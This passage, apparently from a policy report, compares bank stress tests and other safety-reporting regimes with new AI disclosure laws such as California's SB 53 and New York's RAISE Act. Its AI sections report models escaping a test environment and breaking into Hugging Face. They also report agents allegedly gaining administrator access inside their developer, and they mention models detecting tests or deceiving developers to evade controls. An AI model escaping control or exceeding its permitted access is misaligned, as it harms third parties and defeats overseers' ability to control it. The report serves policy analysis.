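The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, tests large banks every year against an imaginary recession. In the 2026 test, unemployment rose to 10%, share prices fell by 58% and commercial property prices fell by 39%. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimated that the 32 banks tested would lose nearly $708 billion but would all stay above the minimum capital ratio. This ratio compares a bank's highest-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, with its assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. For the banks as a group, the ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%.

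The Federal Reserve publishes the results for each bank. Under its normal rules, it also turns them into a "stress capital buffer", extra capital that the bank must hold in good times:

buffer = starting ratio − lowest ratio in the test + four quarters of planned dividends

The buffer must be at least 2.5%. Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of 12%. In the test the ratio falls to 9%, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is 12 − 9 + 0.5 = 3.5%. With the 4.5% minimum for every bank and a 1% surcharge for very large ones, its total requirement is 9%, or $45 billion. If the next test showed a fall of 4 points instead of 3, the requirement would rise by $5 billion.

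A bank that falls below its requirement faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and executives' bonuses. The limits apply automatically, so no official has to decide whether the shortfall is serious enough to act on. At a ratio of 8%, the bank in the example could spend no more than 60% of a measure of its recent earnings on these payments, and at 5.5% it could spend nothing.

The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists the actual requirements for 33 banks. Goldman Sachs, for instance, must meet a total of 11.4%, made up of a 4.5% minimum, a 3.4% stress capital buffer and a 3.5% surcharge. Fourteen of the banks have the lowest possible buffer of 2.5%, two of them because they are new to the test. A bank that easily qualifies for the lowest buffer gains nothing from a slightly better test result, and the same is true of a developer whose model is well inside an AI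 risk tier.

### What publication does to markets and banks

The Federal Reserve ran its first bank stress test in 2009, during the financial crisis. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino found that investors had mostly worked out which banks would be short of capital but learned from the results how large each shortfall was. Share prices fell further at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected. The researchers concluded that the test helped calm the panic. The results showed that 10 of 19 banks needed a total of about $75 billion in capital. This could have made the panic worse, but the government had promised to provide capital to any bank that could not raise it elsewhere.

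Later tests also gave investors new information. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found unusually large share price movements and trading volumes when the Federal Reserve disclosed results, especially for riskier banks and those with more debt. They measured the size of each price movement regardless of direction, so that good news for one bank would not cancel out bad news for another. *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance* examined 12 American and European tests from 2010 to 2018. Banks that passed gained value and became cheaper to insure against default, while the share prices of those that failed fell sharply.

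These studies show that investors react to stress test results, but they don't isolate the effect of publicity. For much of this period, the Federal Reserve could stop a bank that failed the test from paying shareholders as planned, so investors may have been reacting to the possible loss of those payments and not to the news about risk.

The tests also appear to change what banks do. A 2018 study by Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found that American banks subject to the tests reduced lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. This makes the banks safer but can leave some businesses without credit.

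### When banks know the test

Banks complained for years that the stress tests were opaque and that their capital requirements changed too much from one year to the next. In December 2024, industry groups sued the Federal Reserve. The Fed proposed in April 2025 to average each bank's results over two years, and in October to publish its models and scenarios each year for public comment.

Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, voted against the October proposals. He had warned that full disclosure of the stress-test models would be like "handing out ... the test in advance", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expected banks to buy more of the assets whose risks the models underestimate. They could also make their balance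 sheets look safer for the test, or take out temporary loss protection that they could not maintain in a real crisis.

Barr also expected public comments to push the models toward lower projected losses, because a bank will challenge a model that overstates its losses but has no reason to mention one that understates them. He calculated that proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Federal Reserve said that changes to another model, which projects banks' revenue, would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the industry's own estimates, which banks would have an incentive to make more optimistic.

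The banks also had a reasonable case, because nobody outside can correct mistakes in a secret model, and a bank can't easily plan its lending if its requirement jumps for reasons it doesn't understand. But the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase and, as Barr pointed out, did not estimate by how much.

In February 2026 the board froze existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models revised after public comment. Another board member, Lisa Cook, said the freeze reduced banks' temptation to adjust their balance sheets to the published scenarios, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that the buffers were out of date. Outdated buffers can also be too high. Capital One's ratio fell by 3.3 points in the 2026 test, according to The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed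 stress test*, but its frozen buffer is 4.5%. The normal formula would have produced a lower buffer unless the bank's planned dividends exceeded 1.2% of its risk-weighted assets.

The board approved the main changes by six votes to one on 30 September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public can now comment each year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. Averaging will start in 2028, according to a Chinese news report (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly variation in requirements without materially changing their overall level.

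Averaging makes planning easier but delays the response to new risks. If the bank in the example had a result of 3.5% one year and 5.5% the next, its buffer would be 4.5%, or $5 billion less than if the buffer were based on the latest result alone. A similar rule for AI developers would be much more dangerous, because a new model can be far more capable than the last one.

Barr and Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, would prefer to stop using the tests to set capital requirements. Supervisors could then vary the tests freely to look for weaknesses, and banks would gain less from gaming them. But this would bring back the discretion that failed in the 737 MAX case.

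### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who learns the bad news | What follows automatically | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports | NASA, then the industry and public without names | Limited immunity for the reporter | Nobody has to fix the problem |
| Nuclear peer ratings | Chief executives and the insurer | Possible changes in insurance costs | The public can't check the ratings |
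| Nuclear defect reports | The regulator, then the public | Deadlines for notifying the regulator | The company judges which defects count |
| Bank stress tests | Everyone | A capital requirement, with limits on payouts | Banks can fit their business to the test |

Confidential reporting is the best way to hear about near misses, because the people involved have little to lose by describing them. An AI version could protect an engineer who reports skipping a test or seeing a model get out of its test environment. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, where thousands of crews fly similar aircraft. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a detailed account of an unusual failure could easily identify one of them. The system would also be unlikely to reveal a finding that a company's leaders had decided to hide.

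Peer review would face a different obstacle, which is that AI companies compete for the same customers, and a rival could learn from an honest review how advanced a laboratory's unreleased models are. The companies also don't have to pay for one another's accidents. They do share some of the nuclear operators' interest in preventing accidents, because a disaster caused by one AI model would probably bring stricter rules for every developer.

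Cristian Trout proposes a partial remedy in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which applies the nuclear precedent to frontier AI. Trout would make developers liable for catastrophes up to a limit, whether or not they were careless, and require them to insure against that liability. Insurers would then have a reason to study the risks and monitor their customers. The main objection is that insurers know much less about how an AI catastrophe would happen than about how a reactor fails, so the first premiums would be little more than guesses. Trout accepts that insurance can't replace regulation.

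The oil industry's attempt to copy INPO is also a warning. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar safety body that would be independent of the industry's lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute. The industry instead created the Center for Offshore Safety within that institute. AI developers' nearest equivalent to INPO, the Frontier Model Forum, does not inspect its members' laboratories or rate their safety.

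*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine regimes and asks who should audit advanced AI. It recommends that public bodies be directly involved in the most safety-critical model tests, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and companies' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors could do more of the routine work under public supervision. The 737 MAX case supports this division of work, since the FAA had delegated so much to Boeing that it struggled to check the company's claims. But a public tester would need enough specialists to disagree with a developer, and managers willing to back them.

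The banking approach is the hardest to apply to AI. A regulator can raise a capital requirement by a tenth of a percentage point, but it can't adjust access to an AI model as precisely. Banks' losses in past recessions also give the Federal Reserve some basis for its estimates, whereas no comparable record links a model's score on a hacking test to the damage the model would cause.

AI developers could tailor their products to a known test even more directly than banks can, by training a model on the test's tasks. This would be harder under the compromise suggested above for the US framework, which keeps the benchmark secret but publishes the rules around it, especially if the government replaced the tasks regularly. Models could still detect that they were being tested, a problem that has no parallel in banking.

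## What the first disclosure laws have produced

Laws that require AI developers to publish safety information are very new. The American evidence so far comes from eleven months in one state, California, where Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers can meet their duties under the AI Act by following the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

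### What each law requires

SB 53 builds on what leading companies were already doing. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it would turn their voluntary commitments into law (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, July 2025). He took the approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended that the state "trust but verify" by letting companies design their own safety rules and giving the government ways to check them.

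New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after legislators reportedly agreed to change it in January (A&O Shearman, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*). They then replaced the original text with one much closer to California's. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Its law uses the same template but adds an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

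The table is based on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York's *Transparency requirements* (2026) and the Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois dates and penalties match those in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code and AI Act |
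|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same | Same | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
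| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted yearly audit | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary |
| What goes only to government | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Full framework and model reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
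| Internal use | A summary of any risk assessment every three months | The framework must cover it | A summary of any risk assessment every three months | Risk assessment begins during training |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws require a large developer to explain how it defines its capability thresholds and what it does when a model reaches one, and then to follow its own rules. None of the laws sets a threshold itself or forbids the release of a dangerous model. They penalize a developer for breaking its own rules, so a developer with weak rules can comply easily.

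New York came closest to a ban with a bill, passed by its legislature in 2025, that would have stopped large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed that text before it took effect. A large developer must still register to build or operate a frontier model in the state, but *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The fine for not registering is $1,000 a day.

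The EU Code goes further than the American laws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample of what a compliant framework might look like, includes at least one risk tier above the developer's current models and lets the developer proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. The Code does not prescribe the tiers, so the developer still decides where each one begins. The AI Act gives the European Commission the stronger power to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and to fine one that refuses.

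SB 53 deals mainly with catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer can disregard information that is also available from a source other than an AI model of this kind. It therefore can't dismiss a danger on the grounds that a rival's model gives the same help, which a framework like Meta's would allow.

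The law also closes some of the loopholes that companies used in 2025. A developer must publish its report by the time it lets outsiders use a new frontier model. Google's description of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental would no longer excuse a delay, and neither would OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was weaker than an existing model, if those models were above the computing threshold. Use by selected partners also counts as outside use, unless the main purpose of their access is to develop or evaluate the model.

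SB 53 is weaker on what the report must contain. Large developers must include "summaries" of their risk assessments and the results, but not details such as the elicitation method. In the invented hacking test, a developer could report the 48 tasks solved and leave out that it had used only basic elicitation. The law also forbids misleading statements, and the state might call this one misleading, but the developer could reply that it had acted reasonably and in good faith.

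### What companies have published since

The clearest new document is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May 2026 to meet the California requirement. In it, OpenAI promises to assess every new model in four categories: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each model is supposed to get a tier from one to three in each.

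METR's example framework takes the same four categories from the EU Code. Manipulation is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so the Code probably influenced OpenAI's document at least as much as the California law did. OpenAI's new framework also covers loss of control, which its older Preparedness Framework does not assess.

Other public documents are hard to attribute to SB 53, because the leading developers were already publishing frameworks and system cards and the law accepts a system card as the required report. The law may have more effect on companies that used to publish late or not at all.

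Most of the new information goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can't request it under the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports it has received, if any.

### The Midas Project's complaint

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first detailed public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

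OpenAI had not published tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 release in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and classified Astra as "Critical" for cyberattack. But the system cards had no section on any of the four categories in the new framework, and the Midas Project objected in particular to the lack of a loss-of-control assessment. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment.

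OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how the company's practices align with specific regulations.

This reply is reasonable for cyberattacks and weapons, which both frameworks cover. A missing tier for manipulation also matters little under a law about catastrophic risk. The reply is much less convincing for loss of control. OpenAI broke its own framework if it skipped the assessment it had promised, and if it did carry out the assessment, SB 53 required it to publish a summary with the model. OpenAI could argue that other tests in the system cards, such as those for AI self-improvement, served the same purpose, but readers would need to know how those results led to a tier.

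California does not appear to have fined OpenAI over the complaint. A $1 million fine would not hurt much, since it is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough for these duties to apply. It is also less than the FDA could in theory demand for a single drug trial whose results were a year late. A public finding that OpenAI had broken a safety law would probably do more damage, especially with business customers and other regulators.

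### Why the first intrusions fell outside the law

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, California's SB 53 did not require the company to tell anyone. The state said the intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident".

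| What a developer must report | How the Hugging Face intrusion compares |
|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that causes death or injury | No reported injuries, and the models were the intruders |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No reported harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the models, but there were no reported injuries |
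| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception don't count | The closest match, but the state would need evidence of deception and of the higher risk |

Whether an incident meets the first or third definition depends on luck as well as danger. If the same models had broken into a hospital's network and a patient had died, OpenAI would have had to report it, although its safeguards would have failed in the same way. Aviation's confidential reports, by contrast, include near misses.

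The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have helped, because those laws define an incident in much the same way. Wiener blamed Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, including conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

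This change would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, and the word "could" might extend it to some failed attempts. But it would not clearly cover an attack on the developer's own systems, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company.

Bonta made this allegation in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported the case on 16 November. The complaint's cover page cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. According to Bonta, OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

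No court has tested these claims yet, and "losing control" could describe anything from a trivial mistake to a serious attack. If the figure is right, the state learned it through an investigation, not because SB 53 required OpenAI to report each case. Bonta also says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, so even a regulator that can legally demand records may struggle to get a full count.

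### Who checks the companies' claims

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, had predicted some of these problems in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It said the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaint fits that description, since it relied on outsiders noticing that a promised document was missing. They could not have told from public records whether a published assessment was accurate.

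The Illinois audit is meant to fill this gap. Under the Senate's version of the bill, the auditor can see the unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the developer and must receive the same payment whatever it finds. The developer has to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor could settle a dispute like the one over Astra by asking to see the loss-of-control assessment. However, the audit covers only whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. The requirement does not begin until 2028. In New York, a bill introduced in 2026 would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act.

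New York has put more effort into enforcement, although it started late. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened its registration website on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*). A week later the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The oversight office must publish a list of registered developers, so outsiders would know whose reports to look for.

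Assessments of SB 53 depend partly on what people think the law is for. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, treats the law as a way to collect evidence for later policies and calls it a critical first step. It recommends that California get better information about serious incidents, strengthen independent evaluation and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The writers know the law well but are not neutral. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group that inspired the law and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the office that receives the incident reports.

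Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) was less favourable, finding only partial or vague agreement between the law and ten principles of AI governance. But it appeared in January, so it assessed the law's wording rather than its results.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, likes SB 53 because it is narrow. *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave companies room to experiment and let governments write rules for demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. By that standard, there is now a good case for broader incident reporting. Intrusions by AI agents were a hypothetical risk when Newsom signed the law, but several companies have since reported them.

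### The case against mandates

The best argument against these laws is that they may make companies less candid, because a developer can be fined for breaking a promise in its safety framework but not for declining to make one. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by making its framework vaguer. OpenAI is exposed to the Midas Project's complaint because it wrote down four categories and three tiers. A company that said it "may consider" loss of control would have been much less exposed.

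Some signs suggest that developers are keeping their legal promises separate from their other safety commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic each now have one document for their legal duties and another for their main safety policy. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also dropped its unconditional promise not to build dangerous models. But it gave reasons other than the law, chiefly competition, and nothing published shows that the law influenced the decision.

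Legislators could reduce this problem by specifying what every framework must contain, but standards written now may soon be wrong. The laws already rely on a threshold of 10^26 operations, which could become outdated if developers find ways to build dangerous models with fewer. California's legislators also acknowledged that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

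A fixed test would probably go out of date even faster, as Anthropic's quick biology tests did. This is a good reason not to write a particular benchmark into law, but it is a weaker objection to the current state laws, which let developers choose the tests.

The paperwork burden seems modest for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording, so a developer can reuse most of its work, and a procedure that meets the 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. California and Illinois can also accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incidents. Frequent deadlines can still take staff away from better work, as Anthropic found with its own three-month assessments.

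### Proposals for a federal law

A federal law could replace several state laws with one set of rules, but those rules could be weaker. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation later warned against using SB 53 as the national standard, quoting Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

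Some company leaders now say they want much stricter rules. Altman called for federal regulation in September 2026, on the day Fortune reported the Midas Project's complaint. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause, but his plan would let the government block risky training and might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

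This plan would address two weaknesses of the state laws. Evaluators inside a company could see tests it had chosen not to publish, and a government could act on an adverse finding even if the company's own framework allowed it to continue. The waiting period would also apply to models kept for internal use, which the public reports required by the state laws largely omit.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The concern is that leading companies could shape rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. This concern is serious if every developer needs expensive evaluations before training a model. It is less convincing if the law applies only to the largest developers, because the delays would then fall mainly on companies such as Anthropic. Legislators could also limit Anthropic's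 influence by having an independent body define a "much stronger" model and choose the evaluators.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The effect of these laws will be difficult to measure because they cover so few companies. Suppose five of eight developers published complete reports on time before a law took effect and seven did so afterwards. Even if the law had no effect and each developer still had a five-in-eight chance of publishing on time, at least seven would do so about 14% of the time. The real companies also watch one another, so one company's decision can influence several others.

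A rise in disclosure in 2026 could also have come from any of several other changes that year. Models became much better at hacking, the Commission gained the power to fine developers, and the White House set up its own testing scheme under Executive Order 14409. The July intrusions brought more public attention and legal pressure. OpenAI's most important disclosure of the year concerned an incident that SB 53 did not require it to report.

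The laws' different starting dates don't provide a good comparison either, because a developer normally publishes one system card worldwide. A reader in Texas gets the same report as one in California. New York's law may change little in January for companies that already comply with California's, even if it would have had a large effect on its own.

A document is easier to attribute to a law if the law clearly requires it and the company had never published anything similar. OpenAI's written commitment to assess loss of control is the best example so far, but it may be largely a result of the EU Code, and the promised assessments were still missing in September. A count of zero in California's first incident report could mean that developers had a safe year, that they failed to report incidents, or that nothing met the definition of an incident, which excluded the Hugging Face intrusion.
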